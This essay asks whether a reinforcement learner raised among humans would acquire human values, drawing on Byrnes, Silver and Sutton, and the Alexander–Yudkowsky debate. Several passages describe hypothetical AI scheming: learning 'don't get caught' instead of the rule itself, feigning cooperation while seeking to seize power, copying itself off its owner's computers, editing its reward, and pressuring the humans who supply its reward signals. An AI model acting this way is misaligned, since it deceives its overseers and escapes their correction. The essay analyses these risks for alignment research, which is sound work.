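# Could a reinforcement learner brought up among humans acquire human values, and what do innate social instincts contribute?

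## The question and the terms it needs

In reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program tries something, receives a numerical reward that scores the result, and adjusts its behavior. Psychologists describe much of animal and human learning in a similar way. Parents punish children for stealing, and most children grow up averse to stealing itself, rather than only to getting caught. Would a machine that learns from reward also acquire such values if people raised it like a child? Or do children acquire them because evolution gave them social instincts, which the machine would lack?

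In a hypothetical case, a four-year-old girl pockets a classmate's toy car at nursery, and her father finds it that evening and scolds her. The same household has a robot that learns by reinforcement. Its designers gave it a reward for getting new objects and a penalty for being scolded. The robot takes toy cars too, and the father scolds it in the same words and as often as he scolds the girl. After some months, neither steals while an adult is in the room.

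The girl and the robot look alike until an afternoon when nobody is watching and nobody will ever count the toys. If the girl believes this and still leaves the car alone, she has an internalised rule. If the robot takes the car, it had only a rule against being caught, which restrains it only to the extent that it expects detection and punishment.

### How a reinforcement learner works

Researchers call the learner the "agent" and everything it acts on the "environment". *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes a repeating cycle in which the agent uses a rule, called the policy, to pick an action based on its internal state, the environment returns an observation, and the agent updates its state. The agent also receives a reward, a single number that can be negative. In an animal, the reward is the built-in signal that makes food good and pain bad.

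A scolding reaches a learner as a loud noise and a frown, and something has to convert it into a reward. For the robot, a programmer had to write code that recognises a scolding and outputs a negative number. The girl's brain does the conversion, and it could do so in two different ways. Her genome may have supplied a circuit that makes an angry parent unpleasant in itself, or she may have learned that a parent's anger tends to come just before she loses dessert. Two learners can therefore hear the same scoldings and get different rewards from them, and much of the disagreement about upbringing is about this conversion.

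The agent tries to maximise its return, which is the sum of its future rewards, with later rewards counting for less. In the notation of *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024):

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at time $t$, and $\gamma$ (gamma) is the discount factor, which is at least 0 and below 1. The closer $\gamma$ is to 1, the more weight the agent gives to later rewards. If $\gamma = 0$, it considers only the next reward. Keeping $\gamma$ below 1 also stops an endless run of rewards from adding up to infinity.

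In an example with invented numbers, stealing the car brings a reward of +2 at once, 0 on the next step, and −5 from the scolding on the step after that. With $\gamma = 0.9$ the return is 2 + 0 + 0.81 × (−5) = −2.05, so the theft is a net loss. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the return is 2 + 0.25 × (−5) = +0.75, a net gain. If the father finds the car only three times in ten, even the patient agent with $\gamma = 0.9$ can expect about +0.8 per theft.

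The agent has no way to look up its future rewards, so it learns an estimate of them, the value function. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) draws the line this way: reward measures performance right now, and value measures it over the long run. A good agent chooses by value. One common way of learning the estimate is temporal-difference learning, which moves the value of each situation $s$ a little towards the reward that just arrived plus the discounted value of the next situation $s'$:

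$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\,[R + \gamma V(s') - V(s)]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves an estimate. Suppose $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, all the estimates start at zero, and the father always finds the car. The first theft *raises* the value of reaching for the car from 0 to 0.2, because the pleasure comes straight away and the scolding has so far lowered only the value of the moment of discovery. With each further theft, the effect of the scolding spreads back one step. If the agent kept stealing, the value of reaching for the car would not turn negative until the twenty-fifth theft.

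Children learn faster than that, and so would a machine that plans. Some agents learn a model of the environment that predicts what will happen next, and use it to simulate a plan before acting. After a single scolding, such an agent can predict the sequence (take the car, father finds it, reward of −5) and drop the plan.

The agent must also explore, that is, try actions whose results it doesn't yet know, or it would never improve on its first habits. The actions it tries determine what evidence it gets. For example, a robot that never tries stealing when no one is watching has no direct experience of getting away with it.

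### When reward and value come apart

The agent judges a plan by its value function rather than by the reward itself, which matters because the two can disagree. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI systems that would learn roughly as he thinks the brain does, gives a human example in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). Many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. The brain's built-in reward for taking the drug would be high, but the learned value of the plan "take the drug" is low, and they act on the learned value. Some people also alter the reward. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking sickening, and an opioid addict may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

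The value function and the reward can disagree because the agent rates a plan before carrying it out. Training moves the value function towards the rewards the agent has received so far. The two should roughly agree in familiar situations, but the value function can give a new kind of plan a rating that the eventual reward would contradict. The reward then corrects the estimate, but Byrnes worries about plans for which the correction would come too late, such as an AI's plan to copy itself off its owner's computers or to edit its own reward function.

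Addiction can bring years of misery, though, so a perfectly accurate estimate of long-run reward might also weigh against taking the drug, however good the first dose. Some of the gap that Byrnes describes in the drug example is then just the difference between the next reward and all future reward. But the decision still comes from a learned estimate, and that estimate can rest on things other than trying the drug, like seeing what it did to a cousin.

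Stealing could work the same way. A child who has learned to attach a low value to the idea of theft will leave the car alone even when taking it would bring only pleasure. So the mathematics doesn't force a reward learner to learn merely a rule against being caught, but it doesn't rule that out either, because every unpunished theft raises the value of stealing again.

### Knowing, behaving and caring

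People arguing about machines and values often confuse three claims: that the machine will know what people value, that it will behave as they wish, and that it will care about those things itself, which is what parents hope for in a child.

Byrnes illustrates the difference between knowing and caring with a man called Ahmed, who queues for a few minutes and gets an ice cream. An onlooker with no social instincts learns some facts from this, including what Ahmed wants, but they give it a reason to queue only if it already likes ice cream. Byrnes thinks most people also feel a slight pull towards doing as others do, and a stronger one if they admire Ahmed. Understanding other minds doesn't by itself make someone care about them, since hunters and soldiers think hard about what their targets believe and want and still kill them.

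In *The technical alignment problem* (revised 2026), Byrnes borrows a thought experiment from the blogger Scott Alexander, who has also argued the stealing case with the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Aliens land and announce that they created humanity but made a mistake, because people were supposed to eat their children. They ask everyone to line up to receive the missing gene. Even if the aliens could prove all of this, people would understand exactly what their makers intended and would still fight them.

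Good behaviour is weak evidence of caring when the agent would benefit from behaving well anyway. An agent that benefits from cooperating in most situations may still defect in the few where it doesn't. Byrnes adds that psychologists who tried to teach empathy to sociopaths mostly taught them to fake it better. He supports this with a line from Jon Ronson's popular book *The Psychopath Test*, which is weak evidence for so general a claim. Bad behaviour doesn't rule out caring either, since many children who care about not stealing still steal.

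"Human values" here means caring about other people and about norms for their own sake, not following any particular moral code. One family may teach that a toy belongs to the child who got it for her birthday, and another that toys belong to everybody. Children from both families can end up caring about the rule they were taught and about a child who is crying.

### What "innate" and "social instinct" mean

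A trait is innate if the genome and normal development produce it, whatever the particular upbringing. It need not be present at birth, since adult teeth and beards appear years later without being learned. This makes claims about innateness hard to test in children, because a kind impulse that first appears at age three might have matured by then or might result from three years of parenting.

A social instinct is an innate part of the reward system, or an innate bias in learning, that responds to other people and makes care, approval or following norms matter in themselves. Hunger is not a social instinct, even though it gives a baby good reason to pay attention to its mother.

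A social instinct can be much less than the finished behaviour that the word "instinct" tends to suggest, such as a gazelle calf struggling to its feet minutes after birth. A gosling hatches ready to follow a large moving thing that it sees early on, and experience determines which thing. It is usually the mother, but some goslings followed the zoologist Konrad Lorenz. In a child, the innate part might be no more than a tendency to look at faces, to enjoy a smile, or to learn faster from people she likes. Her genes need not specify anything about toy cars or property. If such a bias exists, most of what observers see is still the effect of upbringing, which is one reason why people who watch children learn can disagree so thoroughly about what was innate.

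Byrnes places innate social instincts in the reward system. He claims, without giving a source, that more than 95% of people have innate drives that make empathy and norm-following motivating as ends in themselves. He also admits that nobody has worked out how the brain computes these rewards, though he has tried. He guesses that they depend partly on what a person is thinking, unlike what he calls behaviourist rewards, which depend only on outwardly observable actions and events.

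### Why the question is live

Unlike the robot, today's language models, the systems behind chatbots, begin by learning to predict the next piece of text in a vast body of human writing. Those predictions then serve directly as their output. Byrnes stresses how strange this is compared with human imitation. A person who watches somebody skateboard has to want to skateboard before copying them, and may well not want to if they despise the skateboarder. A language model fresh from this first stage of training copies without any such desire. If it then acts kindly, on his account, it most likely inherited the habit from the people who wrote the text, who already had social instincts. Such a model therefore provides little evidence about what upbringing alone could do.

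Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect the strongest future agents to learn mainly from experience, meaning data that an agent generates by interacting with its environment. David Silver was a central figure in Google DeepMind's game-playing programs, and Richard Sutton helped to found reinforcement learning. They argue that the best human data is running out and that imitation can't take a system beyond what people already know. They expect experience to "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data". Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from around a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs, then generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker. The checker returns a clear verdict every time, but an agent raised in a household would have no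 equally reliable signal that it had stolen something.

Silver and Sutton propose to build the reward for an agent acting in the world from measurable signals, such as heart rate, exam results or carbon dioxide levels. A neural network would take in the agent's interactions with its user and its environment and output a single number as the reward. If the user asked to get fitter, the number might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and the network would learn from those reports, so a little human feedback could steer a great deal of autonomous learning. Silver and Sutton think this could make agents safer in one respect, because an agent could recognise that it was causing distress and change course, and people could correct a bad reward long before, for example, a machine built to make paperclips had used up the planet. They concede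 that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

Byrnes replies that an agent whose reward depends on signs of human satisfaction can get more reward by pressuring or altering the humans who give those signs. He expects such agents to be callous, and kind only while kindness brings them reward. His prediction goes further than his evidence, but he identifies a real gap in Silver and Sutton's account. They describe an agent that adapts its behaviour to avoid human displeasure, without giving any reason to think it would come to care about the people or claiming that it would.

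Both men now have companies devoted to learning from experience. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised 1.1 billion dollars at a valuation of 5.1 billion to build a "superlearner" that would not depend on large stores of human data, according to Exame's *Quem é David Silver* (2026). By September 2026 it had taken on six more "cofounders" (Kahn, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, 2026). Sutton has founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes its aim as agents that learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". This approach is contested, and The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* notes that many researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and some at DeepMind, still think language models can go a long way.

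The kind of agent Silver and Sutton have in mind could still grow up among people. They remark in a footnote that a dog learns entirely from experience, and that human company is part of that experience. But a puppy also descends from dogs that people kept and bred over thousands of years because they took well to human company, and the agent would have no such ancestors.

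## The cookie theft and the dispute over it

Scott Alexander and Eliezer Yudkowsky also debated whether a learner needs ancestors of the right kind in a 2022 chatroom conversation. They published a lightly edited transcript as *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals* (Alexander and Yudkowsky, 2023). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a machine that could do most of the mental work people do.

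Alexander began with an account, which he attributes to psychologists, of children punished for stealing. Most children learn some mixture of "don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing", and the genuine aversion to stealing grows into a wider sense of ethics. Alexander thinks it would survive even absolute power in at least a few people. Sociopaths learn only "don't get caught stealing", and would probably steal all the time if they had absolute power.

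Alexander took Yudkowsky to expect that AIs would turn out like the sociopath. He asked whether Yudkowsky thought this was possible or overwhelmingly likely, and why an AI would fail to internalise a prohibition that most children internalise. He suggested that evolution might have given people a tendency to take punishment as a moral lesson. If so, researchers might find out what that tendency consists of and use it in AI.

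Yudkowsky replied that everything Alexander had listed would go wrong at once, along with several other things. He said that even if one or three of them went as they do in ordinary children, that wouldn't save anyone.

### The fur coat and the parts list

Yudkowsky defended this with an analogy. Some animals grow a thicker coat when the weather turns cold. Such an animal needs everything that a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense the cold and a link from that sense to the fur. An onlooker would be wrong to conclude that the animal is simple and that the cold supplies most of the information about how to make a coat, because a lizard in the same cold stays bald. Responding to the environment therefore takes more innate machinery than ignoring it.

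In the case of stealing, the scolding corresponds to the cold weather and the aversion to theft to the coat. Yudkowsky thinks children come with a "parts list", and that the right treatment leads them to assemble some of those parts into roughly the morality their parents hoped for. On this view, upbringing matters, but the innate parts limit what it can produce. He added that children in fairly bad conditions still develop empathy, though he admitted he had only heard this and hadn't seen formal experiments.

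The analogy defeats the argument that children must have started out blank because they respond to upbringing. But the analogy doesn't show that aversion to theft is much like fur. Children also learn to read and to support a football club, and evolution can't have specifically provided for either. They learn both through a powerful general ability to learn, which is itself innate. Someone who doubts that morality has its own innate parts can therefore accept the whole analogy and say that this general ability is the machinery in question.

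### The cookie

In Alexander's alternative, a five-year-old steals a cookie and his parents punish him. Two rules would explain the punishment, "never steal" and "don't steal if you'll get caught", and he tries both. But at five he is bad at predicting when he will get caught, so he keeps getting punished for taking cookies when he feels sure nobody will find out. He therefore settles on "never steal". Years later he is clever enough to steal without getting caught, but he has stopped testing the second rule.

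Alexander calls this a local maximum. It is like the top of a small hill, from which a climber who only steps upwards can never reach the higher hill nearby. He jokes that it might take an excessive dose of psychedelic drugs to dislodge the rule.

This story involves no moral instinct. It requires a child who misjudges his chances, parents who nearly always catch him, and a learner who eventually stops revising the rule. An AI could meet the first two conditions if people trained it while it was still clumsy and watched it closely. The story also implies, though neither man mentioned it, that children who are good at getting away with things early on should end up less averse to stealing than clumsy children.

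Yudkowsky gave three reasons to reject the story. The first, which he called "facile", was that the Soviet Union had tried raising people on such assumptions and failed. The second, which he called "slightly less facile", was a finding about how people solve a card puzzle. His "actual answer" was the entire field of experimental psychology, which is too broad to check.

Yudkowsky conceded that a similar story could be true of a different rule. A child might learn never to press a red button, and never experiment enough to discover that pressing it is fine as long as she also presses the blue one. He only denied that stealing cookies is such a case, since he thinks humans have many kinds of built-in machinery for dealing with stealing and getting caught.

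This concession matters more for machines than for children. It means that a learner with no relevant instinct can get stuck on a prohibition broader than its own interests require. A machine without social instincts has no instinct about theft, so stealing is like the red button for it. Yudkowsky would need some further reason to think the machine would discover the exception.

### Did the Soviet Union run the experiment?

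Yudkowsky says that the Soviets held a "Skinner-box model" of psychology, named after B. F. Skinner, an American psychologist who trained animals in boxes by rewarding them with food. He says they tried to raise a New Soviet Human by training children in particular ways, but got Old Humans because innate human psychology didn't include what the new kind required. He calls this an experimental test that falsified the model.

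The Soviet case is hard to see as an experiment. Yudkowsky doesn't describe the training or say what would have counted as success, and there was no comparison group of similar children whom the state left alone. Soviet children mostly lived with parents and grandparents, who could praise at home what the school condemned. They also grew up in a country with chronic shortages, where adults who took materials home from the factory often benefited. A reward learner with no instincts would have learned to pilfer there too. The failure is therefore compatible with both Alexander's account and Yudkowsky's, and doesn't favor either.

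One commenter under *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals* bet that there were few serious attempts at blank-slate upbringing and that the people who made them were bad at it, but leaned towards thinking that such an upbringing basically doesn't work. Steven Byrnes, also commenting there, distinguished two ideas that people tend to confuse. He believes that humans learn from reward during their lives, but he calls it preposterous that parents or other authorities get to decide what is rewarding. A government can hand out medals for selflessness, but each citizen's brain determines whether a medal feels good. If the Soviet project failed for that reason, its failure would count against the idea that authorities decide what is rewarding, but not against the idea that people learn from reward.

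### Four cards and a cheat

The card puzzle is better evidence, because psychologists have at least tested people on it under controlled conditions. Peter Wason devised it in the 1960s. Four cards lie on a table, each with a number on one face and a colour on the other. The visible faces are 8, 3, red and brown. The rule is that if a card has an even number on one face, its other face is red. Which cards must you turn over to find out whether the rule is true of these four?

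The answer is the 8 and the brown card. The 8 would break the rule if its back weren't red, and the brown card would break it if its back had an even number. Many people choose the 8 and the red card, but the red card can't break the rule, because odd numbers are allowed to have red backs too. Typically only about one person in ten gets this version right.

In a second version, each card stands for a customer in a bar, with a drink on one face and an age on the other. The rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be over 18. Most people see at once that they should check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, although the logic is the same. The last column of the table gives a third version from the comments.

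| | Even numbers have red backs | Drinkers must be over 18 | Keep hands off a hot stove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn over | 8 | beer | hot stove |
| Turn over | brown | 16 | hand on stove |
| Leave | 3 | cola | cool stove |
| Leave | red | 25 | hand off stove |

The psychologist Leda Cosmides argued in the 1980s that people do well on the bar version because they evolved an ability to detect cheats, people who take a benefit without meeting its condition. To show that familiarity didn't explain the result, she invented rules for imaginary tribes, such as that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. Roughly 75% of her subjects chose the right cards when the accompanying story made cassava a privilege that only tattooed men had earned, compared with a little over 20% when an equally unfamiliar rule just described what people happened to do.

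Psychologists have repeated the basic contrast many times, but they disagree about its cause. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak proposed that people learn general patterns for reasoning about permission and obligation, such as "to do this, you must first have done that". This is called the "deontic" explanation, from a Greek word for duty. People also do well on safety rules, like wearing gloves to handle something dangerous, which involve no cheating. Cosmides's side replied that evolution supplied a separate ability for reasoning about hazards. They could point to supporting evidence, though only from one patient with brain damage, who handled safety rules much better than social exchanges.

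Dan Sperber and his colleagues questioned whether people work through the logic in any of the versions. They argued that people pick whichever cards the wording and context make seem relevant, and they got many more correct answers to ordinary descriptive rules by changing what seemed relevant. Byrnes gives a similar explanation in the comments. He suspects that most people have a shaky grasp of "if" and "then" and rely on everyday rules of thumb. A rule about drinking and age makes sense to them before they have heard all of it, so they don't need the logic.

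Cosmides and her collaborator John Tooby had pointed out that people do badly even with familiar topics, as in "If a person goes to Boston, then he takes the subway". Byrnes answers that although the topic is familiar, common sense doesn't help because you couldn't guess the rule, since Boston is very walkable. Cosmides's tribal rules are harder for Byrnes to explain, because nobody could have guessed those either, though her stories did tell participants why each rule existed.

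Byrnes proposed trying a rule about keeping your hand off a hot stove, where breaking the rule hurts only you. Another commenter then gave the puzzle to text-davinci-003, a language model OpenAI released in 2022, which has no evolutionary history of catching cheats. The model got the standard version wrong ten times out of ten and the stove version right nine times out of ten.

However, the comparison is flawed because a solver could get the stove question right by picking the cards named in it. In the stove question, the task was to choose which cards to turn over to see if anyone had a "hand on a hot stove", and the two correct cards read "hot stove" and "hand on stove". A solver who did the same in the standard version would pick the 8 and the red card, which is the usual human mistake. So the result fits Sperber's account fairly well, but it comes from a handful of trials on one old model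 that had been trained on human writing. It shows that the gap can appear in a learner without an evolved cheat detector, but not what produces the gap in people.

Even if Cosmides is right, the innate talent she describes is for noticing when somebody *else* has broken a rule. A thief could use that talent to judge what his victims are likely to notice. The experiments support Yudkowsky's general claim that humans aren't blank slates, but they don't show that people have an innate readiness to dislike stealing.

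### What fits into 7.5 megabytes

Alexander also wanted to know what these instincts physically are. Could the genome make someone care about another person's pain by adjusting things like how many connections each neuron forms? Ultimately yes, Yudkowsky said, though not in any simple way, and nobody can say how empathy grows out of the genetic wiring instructions. But he did estimate how much room those instructions have. The human genome is about 3 billion base pairs long, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

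$$3 \times 10^9 \times 2 \text{ bits} = 6 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 750 \text{ megabytes}$$

He then supposed that 90% of this is junk and that a tenth of the rest concerns the wiring of the brain:

$$750 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 7.5 \text{ megabytes}$$

An adult brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between neurons. That is about 1.7 million synapses for every bit of wiring instructions in the genome, so the genome can't list them all. It has to contain compact rules for growing a brain that then learns most of its detail from experience.

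Both of the 10% figures are guesses. One commenter doubted that so much of the genome is junk, but also thought a tenth was a generous share for the brain, so the two errors might cancel. Another asked whether the argument would change if the answer were 75 megabytes, or 750. The limited point about synapses wouldn't change, because even the entire genome has only about one bit for every 17,000 synapses.

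Yudkowsky used the small size to explain how empathy could have evolved. Mutations are random, and even a good one takes hundreds or thousands of generations to spread, so new abilities have to be small additions to old ones. He thinks our ancestors already predicted each other by using their own brains to pretend to be the other person. A small change could make them feel some of what they imagined the other person feeling, so that a man winces when someone else drops a rock on their foot. People like that tend to do favours that others appreciate, and they gain allies.

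He gave no evidence for this explanation beyond its plausibility. He was similarly tentative about why human morality wouldn't come with an "unless I get caught" clause. Alexander suggested that our distant ancestors, like bats, were too stupid to use such a clause safely, and that people still rely on the mechanisms that evolved then. Yudkowsky thought this was part of a broader pattern. Evolution also made animals dislike rotten food, because they couldn't have worked out how eating it affects their number of descendants. But he allowed that humans might have a rough version of the clause, since children test what they can get away with. Perhaps a child whom nobody ever punishes concludes that he is a spoiled aristocrat and grows up to behave like one. If so, a social instinct could itself give some children a rule against being caught.

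Engineers train today's AI systems by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a huge number of values to lower a "loss function", a score of how bad the system's outputs are. This method doesn't have to fit anything into 7.5 megabytes, so Yudkowsky sees no reason for it to find the simple trick that evolution found. A commenter was less sure, because honesty is in one sense easier than deception. A liar has to keep the lies consistent with everything else, so training for cooperation might find honesty just because it is simpler. The commenter didn't claim this was likely, and only objected to confidently putting the odds below 10%.

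The estimate also supports the other side's case. Another commenter said the 7.5 megabytes would probably contain learning algorithms, the layout of the networks, the reward function and assorted reflexes, all of which AI researchers already write by hand. If that is right, everything innate about human kindness takes up less space than a few photographs, and a programmer could write it too, though no programmer yet knows what to write.

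### Evolution and childhood

Alexander had already had much the same thought. He asked whether people who understood how the human brain turns punishment into "don't steal" could build AIs with the same design. Yudkowsky said he thought he did understand that part, and that it didn't solve his problems. He argued that no loss function applied to an enormous network would produce anything like an evolved human with a small genome and a childhood. Human morality also reflects a peculiar history, in which our ancestors dealt with each other repeatedly, had imperfect reputations, and got better at both lying and spotting lies without either skill winning out. To get humans again, people would have to "rerun something a lot like Earth", which he assumed he and Alexander would both find immoral.

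Alexander tried once more, asking whether a machine with the size and structure of a brain would learn "don't steal" if it were given a child's experiences. He expected that it would, almost by definition. Yudkowsky thought it obviously wouldn't, and said that a lifetime of human experience isn't even in the right format for gradient descent.

Alexander then decided that he had been confused. In humans, evolution does one kind of learning over millions of years, and a child does another over a few years with a different algorithm. In AI, he now thought, a single algorithm does both in one step. Yudkowsky agreed that this would explain the confusion, and Alexander dropped the subject to rethink it.

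Several commenters thought he had given in too soon. Once a child is born, evolution can affect what she learns only through the brain it gave her. If engineers could copy that starting point, it wouldn't matter that evolution took millions of years to find it. On this view, an AI's development also has two steps. Researchers design its structure, learning rules and rewards, which corresponds to evolution, and then the training run corresponds to childhood.

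One commenter suggested that Alexander was asking what would happen if somebody built such a copy, while Yudkowsky was answering whether anybody could. This seems right, and it makes the disagreement much smaller. Neither has given a reason to think that a faithful copy of a child, brought up as a child, would turn out differently from a real one. They disagree about how close engineers can get to such a copy with the methods they have.

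A later reviewer, who reported about 20 years in or near experimental psychology, firmly agreed with Yudkowsky and did not expect an ordinary reinforcement learner to acquire anything like human values by living among humans. The reviewer called the evidence for complex instincts voluminous but cited none of it. The reviewer also thought that building a machine with something close to human instincts, perhaps without dangerous ones like anger, could work if there were time.

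### Does a childhood rule last?

Byrnes disputes the last step of the cookie story, where the boy stops revising his rule. He expanded his comment into a post, *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL* (RL is reinforcement learning), which contrasts two pictures of learning. In "learn-then-get-stuck", children learn patterns of thought and behaviour and keep them for life. In "continuous learning", people keep adjusting to whatever their own reward system favours in their current surroundings. They learn one set of habits around their parents, another around friends, and another as adults in society. Byrnes thinks continuous learning is the normal case.

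If Byrnes is right, the boy's rule against stealing should fade. After he grows up and leaves home, he will sometimes be able to steal without risk, and he will be rewarded whenever he does. An adult who still won't steal must then be getting some reward for honesty now, and Byrnes would look for its source in social instincts.

His main evidence is that, in twin and adoption studies, adult personality depends much more on genes than on parenting, and that the effects of parenting style fade once children grow up. But such studies explain *differences* between people. If nearly all parents punish stealing, this could have a large effect on everybody without showing up as a difference between families.

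Byrnes also points to rapid cultural change. Americans took up mobile phones and Facebook within a few years, and he says that almost everybody used to oppose gay marriage and almost nobody does now. "Almost nobody" is an exaggeration, since a sizeable minority still opposes it, but a great many adults clearly did change their minds. This doesn't establish whether they did so because their old opinion was no longer rewarded. He also notes that some people have quite different personalities with their families and with their friends.

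He grants that people sometimes get stuck. Childhood phobias can last into adulthood, and regional accents certainly do. He regards these as edge cases, because adult life keeps "shaking the jar". As people move, change jobs and fall in love, they try out other ways of thinking and behaving, at least a little, until they find the ones that suit them.

But in the dialogue Yudkowsky himself described how people stay stuck. Once they believe that something hurts, they don't try it, so they never learn that it has stopped hurting. A commenter on Byrnes's post added that the space of possible ways to live is so large that getting from one region to another could take longer than a lifetime. Changing jobs makes a person test their beliefs about work, but not their beliefs about stealing. The objection therefore works best against rules that adult life forces people to test, and someone can follow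 "never steal" for 60 years without testing it.

Byrnes also objects that parents control a child's rewards less than the start of the cookie story assumes. A child who enjoys defiance is rewarded by each defiant thought, perhaps 3,000 times a day, while a parent gives praise a few times a day and can't see what the child is thinking. The child may not welcome the praise, either. These numbers are illustrative, and Byrnes admits that nobody knows how a brain could make defiant thoughts rewarding. Unlike parents, an AI's developers write the reward function themselves, but they may be no better at seeing what the learner is thinking.

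In the 2025 post *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes doubts that a learner would even start with the better rule. He compares "don't be misleading" with "don't get caught being misleading" and expects the learner to pick up the second one first, because it is directly connected to the other person's annoyance. Both rules require some idea of what the other person believes. With stealing, though, the five-year-old with the cookie could well find the stricter rule easier to learn, because "never steal" requires him only to recognise a theft, while "don't steal if you'll get caught" also requires him to guess what his mother will notice.

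In the same post, Byrnes gives getting stuck a larger role than he did in the earlier one, suggesting that human compassion depends on it. In his hypothesis, which he says is oversimplified, part of the brain learns to recognise other people and updates only while somebody is physically present. It keeps operating after they leave, but its learning pauses, so most people don't gradually learn to betray absent friends just because it goes unpunished.

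He explains lasting fears in a similar way. If the idea of a spider sets off alarm, the alarm can sustain itself through thousands of encounters with harmless spiders. A child who has often been scolded might feel something like that alarm at the thought of taking a cookie, which would make stealing unpleasant even when nobody else is home. This alarm isn't a social instinct, since spiders can set it off as well as parents. So the cookie story might survive Byrnes's objection without any innate concern for other people, provided that the learner can be frightened by its own plans. An ordinary reinforcement learner lacks this capacity unless its designers build it in.

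## Why punishment leaves the learned rule open

Byrnes expects an ordinary reinforcement learner to learn a rule against being caught, however carefully people raise it, and argues for this in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025). His argument concerns a future AI that plans ahead and works roughly as he thinks the brain does. By scheming he means pretending to be cooperative while secretly looking for opportunities to do something terrible, such as seizing power. An AI still counts as a schemer if it behaves well for its whole existence because it never gets such an opportunity.

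### From the scolding to the rule

A father can scold his daughter for stealing only if he finds out about it. Every scolding therefore follows both a theft and getting caught, and the learner can't work out from the reward alone which of the two to avoid.

The father also misses some thefts. Byrnes calls rewards that respond only to outward events "behaviourist", after the school of psychology that studied animals' visible behaviour and left out their thoughts. Byrnes thinks that nearly every reward function in AI research is of this kind. A game score is one example. Another is the reward that developers use to make chatbots polite. A second program, trained on human judgements, reads the chatbot's text and outputs a number, so the same text gets the same reward whether or not the chatbot is sincere.

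A theft is an outward event too, so a behaviourist reward with perfect sensors could punish every theft. The argument therefore also depends on some misbehaviour going undetected. Byrnes thinks this is safe to assume, because misbehaviour includes endless borderline cases, such as failing to mention something the supervisor would only just have wanted to know.

The learner sometimes has to break a rule to discover it, and some of these violations go unpunished. Its rewards therefore usually fit "follow the rule", but they always fit "follow the rule unless you can get away with it". Training moves the value function towards whatever predicts reward best, so Byrnes concludes that the learner ends up with the second rule.

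Byrnes argues that the learner may not settle on "follow the rule" just because it is simpler. In the video game Pac-Man, touching a ghost is bad except when the ghost has turned blue. If MuZero, a DeepMind program from 2019, can learn that exception, he argues, a far more capable learner can learn one about getting caught. He allows that simplicity might break a tie between two rules that fit the evidence equally well, but "follow the rule" fits less well once the learner has got away with breaking it.

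The last step of the argument goes from small violations to large ones. Byrnes compares the AI to a little boy who enjoys being high up on a climbing frame and sincerely says he would like to go to outer space. His parents can easily stop him from going, but to stop him from *wanting* to go, they would have to keep him off every hill and tree. However, the boy enjoys height itself, whereas a cookie thief's reward comes from the cookie, so a learner could come to love cookies without acquiring a general taste for breaking rules. It wouldn't mind breaking them, though, and that is enough for Byrnes's argument, because he thinks an escaped copy gathering money and power would help an AI with almost any aim.

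He admits that this part of the case "isn't airtight". A strategy can be very rewarding without the learner ever adopting it, because reinforcement learning rarely finds the best behaviour in a complicated world. Most objections to his argument start from this admission.

### What a learner gets from watching and listening

Besides punishing a child, parents also explain things and set an example. Byrnes doubts that explanation and example settle which rule the child should learn. The reason is the philosophical distinction between "is" and "ought".

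*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes two kinds of learning that happen in parallel. One updates beliefs from what the learner sees and hears, and the other updates desires from reward. Hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda gives someone a new belief without changing what they want, whereas trying a new activity and enjoying it gives them a new desire.

Watching Ahmed queue for his ice cream is an example of the first kind of learning. It can give the onlooker a reason to queue, but not a wish to queue properly. If the onlooker saw a way to get the ice cream sooner by pushing in unnoticed, nothing it had learned from Ahmed would give it a reason not to.

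The same goes for what the father tells the robot after finding the toy car. He might explain that the other child cried when she couldn't find it. The robot then knows what makes that child cry, and perhaps has a better idea of which thefts people notice. A girl with ordinary social instincts learns the same things, but she also finds the crying unpleasant to think about. So if Byrnes is right, a learner without social instincts gets information from explanations and good examples, but only rewards and punishments can change what it wants.

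### The cookie theft in numbers

A small model makes it easier to see what punishment can achieve. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A stolen cookie is worth +1 to the child, a punishment is worth −4, and $p$ is the chance that the parents catch a theft. The average gain from one theft is then

$$1 - 4p$$

Stealing is worthwhile if this is above zero, which means that $p$ is below 0.25. A clumsy child with $p = 0.6$ loses 1.4 per theft on average and does best never to steal. A skilled child with $p = 0.1$ gains 0.6 per theft on average, even though both children have the same parents, punishments and liking for cookies.

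Now suppose that stealing also makes the child feel guilty, whether or not anybody finds out. Call this guilt $g$. The average gain becomes

$$1 - 4p - g$$

With $g = 1.2$ the gain is $-0.2 - 4p$, which is negative for every value of $p$.

| | Chance of getting caught | Gain per theft without guilt | Gain per theft with $g = 1.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy child | 0.6 | −1.4 | −2.6 |
| Skilled child | 0.1 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
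| Child who can't be caught | 0 | +1.0 | −0.2 |

A social instinct could supply something like $g$, although it is hard to say how a brain might compute it. The instinct would also have to be strong enough to outweigh the gain from theft. With $g = 0.5$, the skilled child still makes a net gain of 0.1 on each theft.

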